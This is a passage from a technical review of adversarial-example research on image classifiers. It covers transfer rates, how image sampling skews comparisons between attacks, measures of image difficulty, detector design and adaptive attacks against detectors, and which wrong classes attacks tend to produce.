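Ozbulak and colleagues call these images fragile, but their test made it easy for an image to fail. It allowed changes almost five times as large as the usual CIFAR-10 limit and several attempts with fresh noise, and an image failed if any one of the seven networks mislabeled it. Half the images failed, but this doesn't mean that a typical network mislabels half of all noisy photographs.

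Adversarial examples made from the fragile images also transferred far more often than those made from the other 9,410. Ozbulak and colleagues attacked every image on each network and tested the result on the other six, which gives 42 pairs of networks. They used PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and MI-FGSM, a repeated version of FGSM that builds up momentum across steps. They aimed the attacks at random classes but counted any wrong label on the second network as a transfer.

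On average across the three attacks, 1,743 images transferred in more than 25 of the 42 pairs, and 585 in fewer than five. The images that transferred most often also tended to need smaller changes. An image near the boundaries of several networks would behave like this, because a change that carries it across one boundary has a good chance of carrying it across another.

### What this does to comparisons between attacks

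Most ImageNet studies attack only a sample of images, often 1,000. To measure how much the choice of images affects results, Ozbulak and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images each. Across these samples, the transfer rate varied by up to 12.5 percentage points, the average L2 change by up to 1.01, and the average L-infinity change by up to 8 levels.

These are extremes, and random sampling alone would produce gaps of about this size. When Ozbulak and colleagues made PGD images with one of the transformers and tested them on AlexNet, 34.2% transferred on average, and the samples ranged from 28.1% to 40.4%. At that average rate, the standard deviation for samples of 1,000 images is 1.5 points, and the highest and lowest of 10,000 samples should lie nearly four standard deviations from the average. Two research groups each drawing 1,000 random images would usually get results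 within a few points of each other. With 100 images, the standard deviation would be almost 5 points, and chance could easily hide a real difference between two attacks.

A non-random sample is the bigger danger. Ozbulak and colleagues ranked the images by the ratio between their second-highest and highest probabilities, which is close to 1 when the network gives two classes nearly equal probability. Between the same two networks, the Carlini-Wagner attack transferred for 12.5% of all images, but for 62.4% of the tenth with the highest ratios and none of the tenth with the lowest. PGD transferred for 88.2% of the highest tenth and 1.7% of the lowest. PGD transferred more often on any given set of images, but testing Carlini-Wagner on easy images would still give a much higher transfer rate than testing PGD on a random sample.

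The average size of successful changes can also mislead, because it leaves out the images on which an attack fails. If those are the difficult images, the attack's changes may look small partly because it is weak. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no average for the most difficult tenth of images because none of its changes to them transferred.

As a remedy, Ozbulak and colleagues suggest leaving out images at both ends of the ranking. This reduced the largest gap in transfer rates from 12.5 to 7.6 points, but it also changes what the experiment measures. Leaving out the top and bottom quarters cut the Carlini-Wagner attack's average transfer rate from 12.5% to 4.0%, because about five-sixths of its transfers had come from the easiest quarter. Running every attack on the same images removes most of the sampling problem without discarding data, and reporting results separately for easy and difficult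 images would show where each attack succeeds.

### Four meanings of "hard"

The word "hard" causes confusion in this literature. Ozbulak and colleagues use it for images that are hard to attack, but elsewhere it usually describes images that the network has difficulty classifying, which are often the easiest to attack. Researchers measure difficulty in at least four ways, which do not always identify the same images as hard.

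**Low confidence** is the simplest measure, but it can disagree with the logit margin. Suppose a network assigns one picture probabilities of 50% for cat and 45% for dog, and assigns another 40% for cat and 6.7% for each of the nine other classes. The second picture has lower confidence but a larger logit margin, 1.79 compared with 0.11. If small logit margins correspond to small input-space margins, the first picture is easier to attack.

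**A small logit margin** corresponds to a high value of the ratio that Ozbulak and colleagues used, which is the second-highest softmax probability divided by the highest. This ratio equals e raised to minus the logit margin, so both rank images in the same order. The study's results therefore test the logit margin on ordinary networks. Images with higher ratios needed smaller changes to transfer, with correlations between −0.54 and −0.66 depending on the attack and the norm. Low confidence predicted this about equally well, with correlations between −0.54 and −0.63.

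These correlations are moderate, and they concern the smallest change that fooled a second network, not the input-space margin. Kendall's correlation also uses a different scale. If the data followed a bell curve, a standard correlation of 0.64 would correspond to a Kendall correlation of about 0.44. That is close to the value for the better of the two exceptional networks that Ngnawé and colleagues found, so the logit margin may be a considerably weaker guide on ordinary networks than on most adversarially trained ones.

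Raina and Gales tested confidence more directly in 2023, on ordinary CIFAR networks. They called an image attackable if the smallest FGSM change that flipped it was below 0.05, and robust if it was above 0.39. To predict which images belonged to each group for a given network, they compared that network's own confidence with a detector trained on the features of three other networks. They scored both methods with F1, which is high only when a method finds most of the right images and raises few false alarms.

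Confidence and the detector were almost equally good at finding attackable CIFAR-10 images, scoring 0.693 and 0.683. When the distances were measured with PGD, the detector did better, with 0.797 against 0.694. Its clearest advantage was in finding images that were robust on all four networks, where it scored 0.565 on CIFAR-100 and confidence scored 0.026. On CIFAR-10, however, confidence was better at finding images that were robust on the one network under test, with 0.501 against 0.435.

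These figures suggest that a network's confidence gives useful information about its own boundaries, but very little about which images will resist attacks on every network. This conclusion is narrower than Raina and Gales's general rejection of uncertainty measures.

They also found that different attacks mostly agree about which images are easy. They ranked images by the smallest successful change under FGSM and compared this order with the orders from five other attacks, including PGD and Carlini-Wagner. The Spearman rank correlations were between 0.82 and 0.95. So the order depends mainly on the images and the network, and an attack that needs little compute, such as FGSM, gives a reasonable first estimate of it.

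**Fragility under noise** depends on how much of the space around an image belongs to other classes, while the input-space margin depends only on the nearest boundary point. Ngnawé and colleagues note that their own measure has the same limitation, since two images equally far from a boundary can have very different amounts of unsafe space around them. The two measures should agree when boundaries have similar shapes around every image, but they can differ when one image has a boundary on one side and another is almost surrounded.

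**Late learning** means that the network starts to label an image correctly only near the end of training. The final boundaries may not reflect this history, since a network can learn an unusual cat picture late and still end up with a wide margin around it. Confidence, logit margins and noise tests all use the finished network, so they cannot distinguish that picture from one with the same margin that the network learned early. Testing whether late-learned images are easier to push across a boundary would require a record of the network's predictions during training and a measurement of each image's margin at the end.

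### When training uses the measure

Some training methods use a measure of how easy each image is to attack, which can make that measure less reliable. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT) gives more weight to images whose predicted class PGD can change in few steps. The reasoning is that even large networks struggle to fit all adversarial examples, so training should concentrate on those near the boundary.

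If κ is the number of PGD steps for which an image keeps its correct label and K is the total number of steps, the weight before rescaling is

(1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))) / 2

where λ is a setting that shifts the whole curve. With λ at 0 and ten steps, an image that falls immediately gets a weight of almost 1. One that lasts five steps gets 0.5, and one that survives all ten gets about 0.00005, so training practically ignores it. The method uses equal weights for an initial period, because distances to the boundary mean little before the network has learned where to put it.

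In the reported results, GAIRAT trained on CIFAR-10 alone classified 53.8% of images correctly under 20-step PGD, compared with 46.7% for plain adversarial training. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, found that this lead depended on the attack. They multiplied the logits by 10 before softmax when computing the attack's steps, then tested the resulting images on the unmodified network. GAIRAT's accuracy fell to 43.9%. The same change weakened the attack against plain adversarial training, whose accuracy rose to 52.6%. Under the stronger of the two attacks for each network, GAIRAT is almost three points less accurate than plain adversarial training.

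Multiplying all the logits by 10 does not move any boundary, because the highest logit stays the highest. It only changes the direction in which the attack searches. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss weights each wrong class by its probability. If a network's logits are all close together, many classes influence the search at once, in different directions. Multiplying the logits by 10 shifts more of the weight to the leading wrong class, which may explain why the modified attack worked better on GAIRAT. Hitaj and colleagues themselves attribute the result to gradient masking, meaning that the network's gradients are misleading or very weak, which hinders attacks without making the network truly robust.

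Hitaj and colleagues report that even 200 small PGD steps hardly reduced GAIRAT's accuracy, so running the attack for longer did not reveal the model's weakness. Training that weights images by how many PGD steps it takes to flip them may therefore give almost no weight to images that a better attack would flip easily.

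## Where attacked images land in feature space

An attack's stopping rule largely determines how far past a class boundary the attacked image ends up, so measurements of attacked images depend on the attack's settings as much as on the network.

### One cat and three stopping rules

Suppose a cat image has logits of 6 for cat and 4 for dog, and each unit of L2 change in the best direction closes the gap by 10. The dog boundary is then 0.2 away. DeepFool stops 2% past it, where dog leads by 0.04 and the two classes are almost equally likely. A fixed-budget attack with an L2 limit of 0.5 spends the whole budget, which leaves dog 3 ahead and about 20 times as probable as cat. A Carlini-Wagner attack with κ at 20 continues to 2.2, eleven times as far as the boundary. (On a real network the boundary bends, so the gap would not close at a steady rate.)

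A second cat image has a gap of 4.5 and lies 0.45 from the boundary. DeepFool again stops just past the boundary, and the Carlini-Wagner attack again produces a dog lead of 20. But the fixed-budget attack has only 0.05 of its budget left after crossing, so dog leads by just 0.5. Under a fixed budget, images that start closer to the boundary end up farther past it.

In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of κ on 100 CIFAR-10 images. They attacked each image with Carlini-Wagner, then attacked the result again and counted the steps until its label changed a second time. The average rose from 1.4 steps at κ = 0 to 24.5 at κ = 6, while the average size of the first attack's changes doubled from 0.41 to 0.82.

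### Past the boundary but not among the dogs

An image well past the dog boundary may still have features in the network's inner layers that differ from those of dog images. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) treated distance from the boundary and distance from the data separately in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. They assumed that an attacked image lies off the thin sheet of natural images, which leaves three possible positions: far from the images of its new class; close to them but far from the boundary, in a pocket of the wrong class; or close to both the new class and the boundary.

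To measure closeness to the data, they used the penultimate-layer features of the training images that belong to the predicted class. An image with features h gets the density score

K(h) = Σ exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖² / σ²)

where the sum runs over those training images and σ sets how quickly a neighbour's contribution fades. An image in the middle of the dog cluster scores high as a dog, and one in empty space scores close to zero. Density can't identify an attacked image that lands close to its new class, so they added a measure of uncertainty. They ran the network 50 times with a random selection of its units switched off and recorded how much the output varied.

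They then ran BIM with two stopping rules. One version stopped at the first wrong label, and the other ran for a fixed number of steps, well past the average crossing point. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 change was 0.48 for the early stop and 2.14 for the long run.

With the early stop, the network was more uncertain about 83.4% of the attacked images than about their clean originals, as expected near a boundary. With the long run, this was true of only 4.0%. Yet density fell for 98.8% of the images in the long run, compared with 76.4% with the early stop. So the long run generally made the network more confident in the wrong label, even though the attacked features resembled the new class's training images less than the clean features had resembled those of the old class.

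Overshooting could produce this combination. Lengthening a feature vector in the dog direction keeps raising the dog logit, but the feature vectors of real dog images only reach a certain length, and the space beyond is empty. Feinman and colleagues compared only densities, so the attacked images might instead have landed to one side of the real dog images.

The pattern was weaker on MNIST, where uncertainty rose for 60.7% of the images even in the long run, and density fell for 90.5%. On MNIST, a detector that combined the two measures was better at catching the early-stopped images, with a score of 97.2% against 82.1% for the long-run images. On CIFAR-10, it was better at catching the long-run images, with a score of 95.4% against 81.1% for the early-stopped ones. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean or noisy one.

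Feinman and colleagues also followed a few MNIST digits step by step through the attack. Density fell for the true class and rose for the wrong one, and the two curves usually crossed near the step where the label changed. In those few cases, the attack moved the features towards the wrong class's images as well as away from those of the true class.

### The right direction, at varying lengths

Late in training, the features of many networks settle into a pattern simple enough to use in calculations, which Papyan and colleagues named neural collapse in 2020. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, further training draws the features of each class together around their mean. Measured from the average of all the features, the class means become equal in length, with the same angle between every pair. With ten classes, that angle is 96.4 degrees. The final layer's weight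 vectors line up with these means.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023, revised 2024), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained two kinds of CIFAR-10 network for 400 passes through the data until neural collapse appeared. They then attacked the training images with ten steps of untargeted PGD and a budget of 8 levels. After the attack, the features grouped by true class no longer formed any clear structure, whereas random noise of comparable size barely disturbed the pattern.

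When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by predicted class, a structure reappeared. The mean of the images now labelled "dog" pointed in almost the same direction as the mean of the clean dogs, although the new means had unequal lengths. They describe the features as leaping from one cluster to another. This result wasn't obvious in advance, because untargeted PGD only has to make the true class unlikely.

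Untargeted attacks also produce some wrong labels much more often than others, which makes the groups uneven and can distort these measurements. Su and colleagues therefore ran a targeted attack that aimed every image at the next class in a fixed cycle. It succeeded on every image, so all ten groups stayed the same size. The angles between the group means were again nearly equal, but the means differed in length, and the features within each group were still scattered.

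These angles describe averages, so they do not show that each attacked image points towards its new class. If two feature vectors of equal length point 40 degrees away from the dog mean, on opposite sides, their average points in exactly the same direction as the dog mean. That average is also 23% shorter than either vector, so a short mean can come from short feature vectors, from vectors that point in different directions, or from both.

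A feature vector that has the right direction but is short lies closer to a boundary. Suppose collapse is perfect, the final layer's constants favour no class, and a clean dog's feature vector has length 1. All nine boundaries are then about 0.75 away. An attacked image with the same direction and half the length is 0.37 from each of them, while turning the full-length vector 11.4 degrees towards the cat mean leaves it 0.60 from the cat boundary. Halving the length therefore reduces the margin more than that turn does, and a vector can be close in angle to the dog mean without being deep among the dogs. The half-length vector is also far from the clean dogs, whose vectors all have length near 1, so it would get a low density score.

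For each layer, Su and colleagues built a simple classifier that gives an image the label of the class whose mean features are nearest. The attack had fooled the full network almost every time, but the early-layer classifiers still labelled about 40% of the attacked images correctly, in both training and test data, compared with 10% for guessing. This fits the finding by Valentim and colleagues that attacked images stay close to their originals in the first layers. The attack targeted the network's final output rather than these classifiers, so the result doesn't show that they would work as a defence.

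Adversarial training changed where the attacked images landed. On the training set, clean and attacked features formed the same ten-pointed pattern, with the attacked ones more spread out. TRADES, another method of training robust networks, did not produce this pattern, so a network can resist attacks without forming it.

Collapse also does not hold on test images. Su and colleagues confirmed this earlier finding for ordinary networks and saw even less collapse on test data in robustly trained ones. The calculation above is therefore a guide only to attacked training images. The clean features of test images are more scattered, and most published t-SNE plots of attacked CIFAR-10 features use test images.

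### Attacking the image a second time

Feature-space distances do not show how much an attacked image's pixels must change before its label changes again. Zhao and colleagues estimated this with CLEVER, which uses the network's gradients around an image to approximate the smallest change that flips its label. They applied it to the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images and to adversarial examples made from them by attacks including JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a large amount.

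| CIFAR-10 images | Estimated change needed to flip the label | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.385 | – |
| FGSM | 0.274 | 0.71 |
| BIM | 0.033 | 0.86 |
| JSMA | 0.013 | 0.96 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0005 | 1.00 |

Clean images have an estimated distance to a boundary 770 times that of Carlini-Wagner examples, but only 1.4 times that of FGSM examples. The 90% confidence intervals for clean and FGSM images overlap widely, so this sample doesn't establish that FGSM images were nearer a boundary than clean ones. FGSM takes a single large step, which can carry an image as far past the boundary as it started in front of it.

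CLEVER took about 19 minutes per CIFAR-10 image, so Zhao and colleagues used a faster test for their detector. The detector attacks every incoming image and counts the steps until the label changes. If the count is lower than usual for clean images, it treats the image as adversarial. The last column of the table gives the detector's score when it attacks with BIM. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random clean image. It rises as the distance to the boundary shrinks.

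Clean images near a boundary also flip quickly, so the detector has to reject some of them. One version set its threshold to flag 10% of clean images. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low FGSM score partly to the network, which was only 80.3% accurate and whose clean images were easy to flip. On a different CIFAR-10 network, the FGSM score was 0.90, but the Carlini-Wagner score fell to 0.92. An attack's name is therefore a poor guide to where its images land unless its settings are also known.

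### Going back across the same boundary

In 2026, Morimoto and colleagues pushed each adversarial example away from its wrong label until the label changed, and took the new label to be the original one. This works only if the nearest boundary in that direction is the one the first attack crossed. The test therefore shows which class lies next to the attacked image and how close that class is.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with DeepFool as the second attack. LocalSearch and HopSkipJump are black-box attacks: LocalSearch changes a few pixels at a time and uses only the network's probabilities, while HopSkipJump uses only its labels. The last column covers attacks aimed at the class the network ranked fifth on the clean image, with the right class ranked first.

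| First attack | Average L2 change | Further change to flip the label again | Original label recovered, untargeted | Original label recovered, fifth-ranked target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.14 | 0.0032 | 99.1% | 12.2% |
| BIM | 0.27 | 0.0005 | 99.7% | 84.7% |
| DeepFool | 0.20 | 0.0030 | 99.9% | – |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.16 | 0.0003 | 99.8% | 84.5% |
| JSMA | 0.72 | 0.0041 | 99.4% | 75.8% |
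| LocalSearch | 5.76 | 0.0194 | 91.3% | – |
| HopSkipJump | 0.47 | 0.0006 | 99.1% | 82.8% |

After the untargeted attacks, nearly every image was a tiny step from its original class. Even the FGSM images needed a further change of only 0.0032 to return to that class. Morimoto and colleagues used the default settings of an attack library, and the FGSM default probably searches for the smallest step that works. A fixed step of 8 levels would have moved the images by about 1.74 instead of the actual 1.14, leaving many of them well past the boundary.

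When they combined their method with Zhao and colleagues' detector, they used that detector's experimental setup and different networks. With BIM as its attack, the detector caught 81.2% of the FGSM examples on CIFAR-10. The second attack gave the right label to 63.9% of all the FGSM examples, or about 79% of those caught, well below the 99.1% in the table. The different networks may explain part of the drop, but the different settings are also a likely cause.

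LocalSearch gave the weakest untargeted result on CIFAR-10. Morimoto and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a step that brings the image back to the edge of the wrong region. Its images landed further inside that region than those from the other attacks, but a change of 0.0194 was enough to flip them again, about an eighth of the 0.16 that Carlini-Wagner needed to flip clean images on the same network. HopSkipJump uses no gradients, but it ends with a search back towards the original image, so it stops at the boundary. Its images can be very far from the originals and still be right beside a boundary. On ImageNet it changed them by an average of 23.1, compared with 0.15 for Carlini-Wagner, yet a further change of about 0.0001 flipped them again.

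After a Carlini-Wagner attack, DeepFool's change to the image almost exactly reversed the attack's change, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the exact reverse. After LocalSearch, the similarity was 0.008, so the two changes were nearly perpendicular. DeepFool still restored the original label in 91.3% of cases, which means that the original class lay close by in a direction unrelated to the attack's.

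Targeted attacks were harder to undo. When FGSM aimed at the runner-up class, the second attack recovered 96.6% of the labels, but recovery fell to 27.1% for the third-ranked class and 12.2% for the fifth. The average change grew from 1.06 to 9.18 over the same range. For Carlini-Wagner, the average change grew only from 0.16 to 0.27, and recovery stayed at 84.5%. For HopSkipJump on ImageNet, recovery dropped from 81.8% for the runner-up to 56.7% for the fifth-ranked class.

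When a second attack fails to return an attacked image to its original class, the image may still be right beside a boundary, with a third class on the other side. Morimoto and colleagues use t-SNE to illustrate two such failures on CIFAR-10, both from FGSM attacks on the fifth-ranked class. In one, the second attack moves the image into a class that appears to lie between the wrong class and the original. In the other, the image appears close to its original class but moves into a different one. The final labels are reliable because they come from the network, but the plot can misplace single points and doesn't show boundaries, so it can't confirm either explanation.

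### Close in one direction, far in most

In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) moved from each CIFAR-10 image along 1,000 random, mutually perpendicular directions. For each direction, they recorded the distance to the first class boundary and the class on the other side.

One of their examples is an image of a deer that several attacks caused to be classified as a horse. After a Carlini-Wagner attack with κ at 0, moving the image a short distance in most directions changed the label back to "deer". If the boundary near the image were flat, about half of the directions would lead away from it. The image seems to sit in a small bulge of the horse region, with the deer region on nearly every side.

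Morimoto and colleagues found something similar by adding noise. They made 25 copies of each adversarial example, added noise of L2 length 1 to each copy, and took the most common label. On CIFAR-10, this recovered the original label for 81.8% of the Carlini-Wagner examples. They would have expected about 50% if the nearby boundary were flat.

A defence called region classification uses the same fact. It labels an image by majority vote over the network's predictions for random points in a small cube around the image. In He and colleagues' tests on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it correctly labelled 71% of the κ = 0 examples, all of which the network got wrong without the vote.

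OptMargin, an attack designed by He and colleagues, aims to defeat region classification. It adds up the Carlini-Wagner loss for 20 copies of the image, 19 of them shifted in random perpendicular directions, and looks for the smallest change that makes the network mislabel them all. Region classification labeled only 5% of the resulting images correctly.

Surprisingly little extra change was enough to keep the wrong label under random shifts. With colour values from 0 to 1, the average L2 change was about 0.18 for Carlini-Wagner with κ at 0, 0.25 for OptMargin and 0.62 for Carlini-Wagner with κ at 40. The random shifts were much longer, at 1.74, but a random shift in 3,072 dimensions is almost parallel to any given boundary and typically moves the image only 1.74/√3,072, or 0.03, towards or away from it. If the boundary were flat, an image 0.07 past it would keep its wrong label under about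 98% of such shifts.

An OptMargin image can therefore resist noise and still be closer to a boundary than its clean original was. He and colleagues searched along random directions, so they measured how much of the surrounding space belonged to other classes, not the input-space margin. They also checked for a boundary only at intervals of about 0.43, more than twice the distance at which an attack could flip a typical clean image.

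The surroundings of adversarial examples still differed from those of clean images, in that most directions tended to lead to one neighbouring class, especially after the κ = 0 attack. He and colleagues trained a small network to recognise adversarial examples from the list of distances and the mix of neighbouring classes. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a version trained on OptMargin examples missed 5.3% of them and wrongly flagged 8.4% of clean images. The test set had only 100 examples, so these rates are rough.

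A version of the detector trained on κ = 0 examples missed 3.2% of that kind but 56.8% of the OptMargin examples, because it had learned to recognise the places where one attack's images land. FGSM examples were harder to recognise. Even a version trained on them missed 32.9% and wrongly flagged 20% of clean images, probably because the attack's single large step had carried many FGSM examples well past the boundary.

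### When the attacker knows about the detector

All these detectors rely on a trace of the attack's stopping rule, and an attacker can change that rule. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods, including Feinman and colleagues'. They wrote a new loss function for each, so that the attack had to fool both the classifier and the detector, and defeated all ten. Five of the methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images still looked the same as the originals.

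They concluded that the supposed differences between adversarial and natural images are not intrinsic. For the density account, this means that attacks that ignore density commonly produce images in low-density regions, but an attack can avoid those regions.

Fooling two checks at once may be harder. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an attack that took account of a density detector. A setting called κ controlled how far past the class boundary the attack pushed each image. With κ at 0, the images stayed beside the boundary and got past the density check, but a check on the network's confidence caught them. With κ at 5, the images lay further in, and none got past the density check on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. However, this was a single attack, and Carlini and Wagner warn that the most obvious choice of loss function often makes a defence look much stronger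 than it is.

Zhao and colleagues tested their detector against attackers who raise κ, since a larger κ makes the label harder to flip back. On MNIST the detector caught every example up to κ = 15 and missed about 3% at κ = 20, all of which an additional detector for large changes caught. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with the L2 change capped at 1.6, the attack succeeded at most 3% of the time against the combined defence. The cap accounts for part of this low rate, because at κ = 15 and above the attack could not fool even the undefended version of this network within the limit.

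They did not test an attack that optimises directly against the detector. They call it infeasible because the number of steps in the second attack is not a smooth quantity that gradient descent can increase. But an attacker could optimise a smooth substitute, as OptMargin does when it replaces a majority vote with a sum of losses. OptMargin would probably not be enough, since its images resist random shifts and the detector uses directed ones. The attacker would need a substitute that keeps the image away from the boundary in the directions the second attack would follow.

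## Which wrong classes attacks produce

One hypothesis is that an attack moves an image into a class the model already scored highly. If so, a successful untargeted attack should change each image's predicted class to the one the model ranked second on the clean image, and the confusion matrix for adversarial images should resemble the one for clean images.

An attack can produce each image's runner-up class, the one the network scores second highest, without matching the network's ordinary mistakes, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a network labels 940 of 1,000 cat photographs correctly and mistakes 40 for dogs and 20 for frogs. Among the 940, the runner-up is frog for 500 and dog for 440. An attack that always produces the runner-up turns most of these cats into frogs, although the network's ordinary mistakes are mostly dogs. An attack that ignores the individual image and randomly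 turns two thirds of the cats into dogs and one third into frogs matches the proportions of those ordinary mistakes, but it produces the runner-up only 49% of the time, by chance.

### How to test each prediction

For single images, the natural measure is the top-k hit rate, the share of successful attacks whose wrong label was among the model's k most likely classes for the clean image. The right class normally ranks first, so a top-two hit means the wrong label was the runner-up, and a top-five hit means it was one of the four classes ranked just below the right one. If wrong labels were spread evenly, the top-two hit rate would be 11% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. The top-five hit rate would be 44% on CIFAR-10, which makes it almost useless there, and 0.4% on ImageNet.

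The even spread is a weak baseline, as the 49% in the cat example shows. A stricter baseline comes from shuffling the wrong labels among all attacked images of the same true class and counting the hits again. If the hit rate barely drops, the ranking for each image added little to what its true class predicted.

One way Carlini and Wagner chose targets in 2016 was to attack every wrong class in turn and keep the one that needed the smallest change. Recording how often that class is the runner-up would show whether the runner-up is the nearest class, regardless of which class an untargeted attack reaches. Carlini and Wagner reported the sizes of the changes but not the classes.

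One way to compare two confusion matrices is to rank the wrong labels for each true class by how often they occur in each matrix, then correlate the two rankings. On CIFAR-10 each class has nine wrong labels, and correlations between unrelated rankings of nine items have a standard deviation of about 0.35, so the result for a single class is weak evidence. Averaging over all ten classes reduces the standard deviation to about 0.11 if their correlations are independent. Some labels may also be common mistakes for every class. To check this, one can compare the errors on attacked cat images with the clean errors for trucks, horses and other classes. If the same labels are common mistakes for every class, the match will be about as good as with the clean errors for cats.

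The main practical obstacle is that networks make few errors on clean images. A CIFAR-10 network that is 95% accurate makes 500 errors on the test set, an average of fewer than six for each of the 90 pairs of true class and wrong predicted class. ImageNet has 999,000 such pairs and only 50,000 validation images. Averaging the softmax probabilities of all clean images in a class, instead of counting errors, would give a value for every pair.

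### How often the runner-up wins

Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022), in *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks*, came closest to a direct test for single images. They attacked three networks trained on Places365, a dataset of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, and recorded where the wrong label had ranked among the network's predictions for the original image.

| Network | FGSM: runner-up | FGSM: second to fifth | DeepFool: runner-up | DeepFool: second to fifth |
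|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 29.9% | 58.2% | 73.4% | 94.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.9% | 70.4% | 67.1% | 94.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 41.1% | 73.9% | 65.8% | 92.1% |

If the wrong predictions were spread evenly across classes, 0.3% would fall on the runner-up and 1.1% on the four classes together. The runner-up is therefore by far the best single guess, but for FGSM that guess is wrong more often than right.

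The DeepFool figures are less reliable. The percentages for ResNet-50 all match whole numbers out of 38, which suggests a very small sample, and 25 hits out of 38 would give a 95% interval of about 50% to 79%. For AlexNet, the printed total for second to fifth place is 97.1%, but the four separate figures add up to the 94.7% in the table. DeepFool also seems to have failed on many images, because ResNet-50 was still 42.5% accurate after the attack, and its accuracy would have been lower if every prediction had changed.

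The gap between the two attacks, if it is real, is in the opposite direction from the earlier feature-space example, where the minimal-norm attack crossed into frog and the gradient attack moved toward dog. That example assumed very small steps, but FGSM takes one large step, which can move an image through the runner-up's region and out the other side.

Li and colleagues have some indirect evidence for this. They tried to guess an attacked image's original label from its wrong label alone. For each wrong label, they took images that they had already attacked and that had received that label, averaged the class probabilities from before the attack, and guessed the class with the highest average. For FGSM on AlexNet, this recovered the original label 15.8% of the time, against 0.3% for a random guess. Recovery fell to 8.3% when they required the attack to give the wrong class a probability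 above 90%. They suspect that the attack can't reach such confidence in its usual classes and produces other classes instead. They did not report how often the wrong class was still the runner-up.

The networks' low accuracy complicates these results. ResNet-50 mislabels 46% of the clean scenes, and Li and colleagues attacked the label the network gave, whether or not it was correct. When the network is wrong, its second-ranked class may be the true class, and an attack that changes the label to that class corrects the error. After FGSM, 16.7% of the images had the right label.

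### The ImageNet counts

The largest count comes from Ozbulak and colleagues (2021), who found the 71% top-five share cited at the start. It covers 289,244 adversarial examples, 173,549 from PGD and 115,695 from Carlini-Wagner, each made on one of seven networks and able to fool another. The top five classes are taken from the fooled network's ranking. The share is 71.5% for PGD, 70.5% for Carlini-Wagner and 71.1% overall.

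The paper's text gives the number of top-five examples as 215,717, which would be 74.6% of the total. This is probably a misprint for 205,717, since changing that one digit gives 71.1%.

The published tables include a figure for the top three classes, 59.6%, but not for the runner-up alone. If the runner-up is at least as common as the third-ranked class, it accounts for 30% to 60% of the examples. Li and colleagues' FGSM results are at the low end of this range.

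According to the companion paper, Ozbulak and colleagues picked each target at random from the wrong classes and, if the attack failed, picked another, up to five times. Random selection doesn't favour similar classes, so the choice of targets did not produce the result.

The stopping rule may have raised the 71% figure. After every step of an attack, the researchers checked the other six networks and saved the smallest change that fooled each one. The saved image has only just left its class on that network, so its new label there is likely to be a class with a nearby boundary. The 71% therefore describes the first boundary an image crosses on the way to a randomly chosen class, and it could be much lower for images that an attack pushes further.

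The sample also favours images whose labels are easy to change. Using two attacks on 19,000 images across 42 pairs of networks gives about 1.6 million attempts, of which 18% transferred. The companion paper calls an image fragile if simple noise can change its label. Fragile images transfer far more often than the rest, and each can be counted dozens of times. If they also tend to have a strong runner-up class, they would raise the top-five share. Counting each image once would show how much this matters.

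### Dogs that stay dogs

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, so each class belongs to a series of broader categories. Ozbulak and colleagues counted how often an attacked image stayed within the same broader category. In the table below, the even-spread column shows how often this would happen if an image were equally likely to be assigned to any of the 999 wrong classes.

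| Category | Classes | Stayed in the category | Even spread | Landed in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% | 80.0% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 75.9% |
| Machines | 14 | 19.6% | 1.3% | 80.3% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |

The result for felines is more striking than the often-quoted 84.6% for canines. When an attack changes the class of a feline image, the new class is another feline half the time, even though there are only 12 other feline classes. That is more than 40 times the rate expected if the wrong classes were spread evenly.

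Mechanisms are an exception because their wrong labels were almost never other mechanisms, even though nearly two thirds were among the top five classes for the clean image, close to the overall rate. The classes that are similar to a network are mostly the ones WordNet groups together for dogs and birds, but often not for manufactured objects, perhaps because WordNet groups many objects by purpose, and two objects with the same purpose can look nothing alike. The ranking for the clean image predicts the wrong label about as well in both cases, while similarity of meaning predicts it only where classes with similar meanings also look similar.

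Ozbulak and colleagues did not count how often ordinary errors on clean images stay in the same category. Comparing that rate with the rate for attacks would test the prediction about confusion matrices without the empty cells, because there are enough clean errors to fill a table of a few dozen categories. If 85% of misclassified clean images of dogs also stay among the canines, attacks produce the usual mistakes in greater numbers. A rate of only 60% would mean that errors caused by attacks fall in neighbouring classes more often than ordinary errors do.

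### A few wrong labels for each class

Several groups have found that, on datasets with ten classes, attacked images of one class tend to be misclassified into the same few wrong classes. Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, found this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 5,000 FGSM examples for each dataset, 500 per class. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, attacked an MNIST network with PGD and found that 39.3% of the zeros became sixes and 39.5% of the sevens became threes. An even split among the nine wrong classes would put 11% in each. They suggest that it is easier for an attack to reuse strokes already in the image. In the pictures they generated from the network's inner layers, the "6" keeps most of the original zero.

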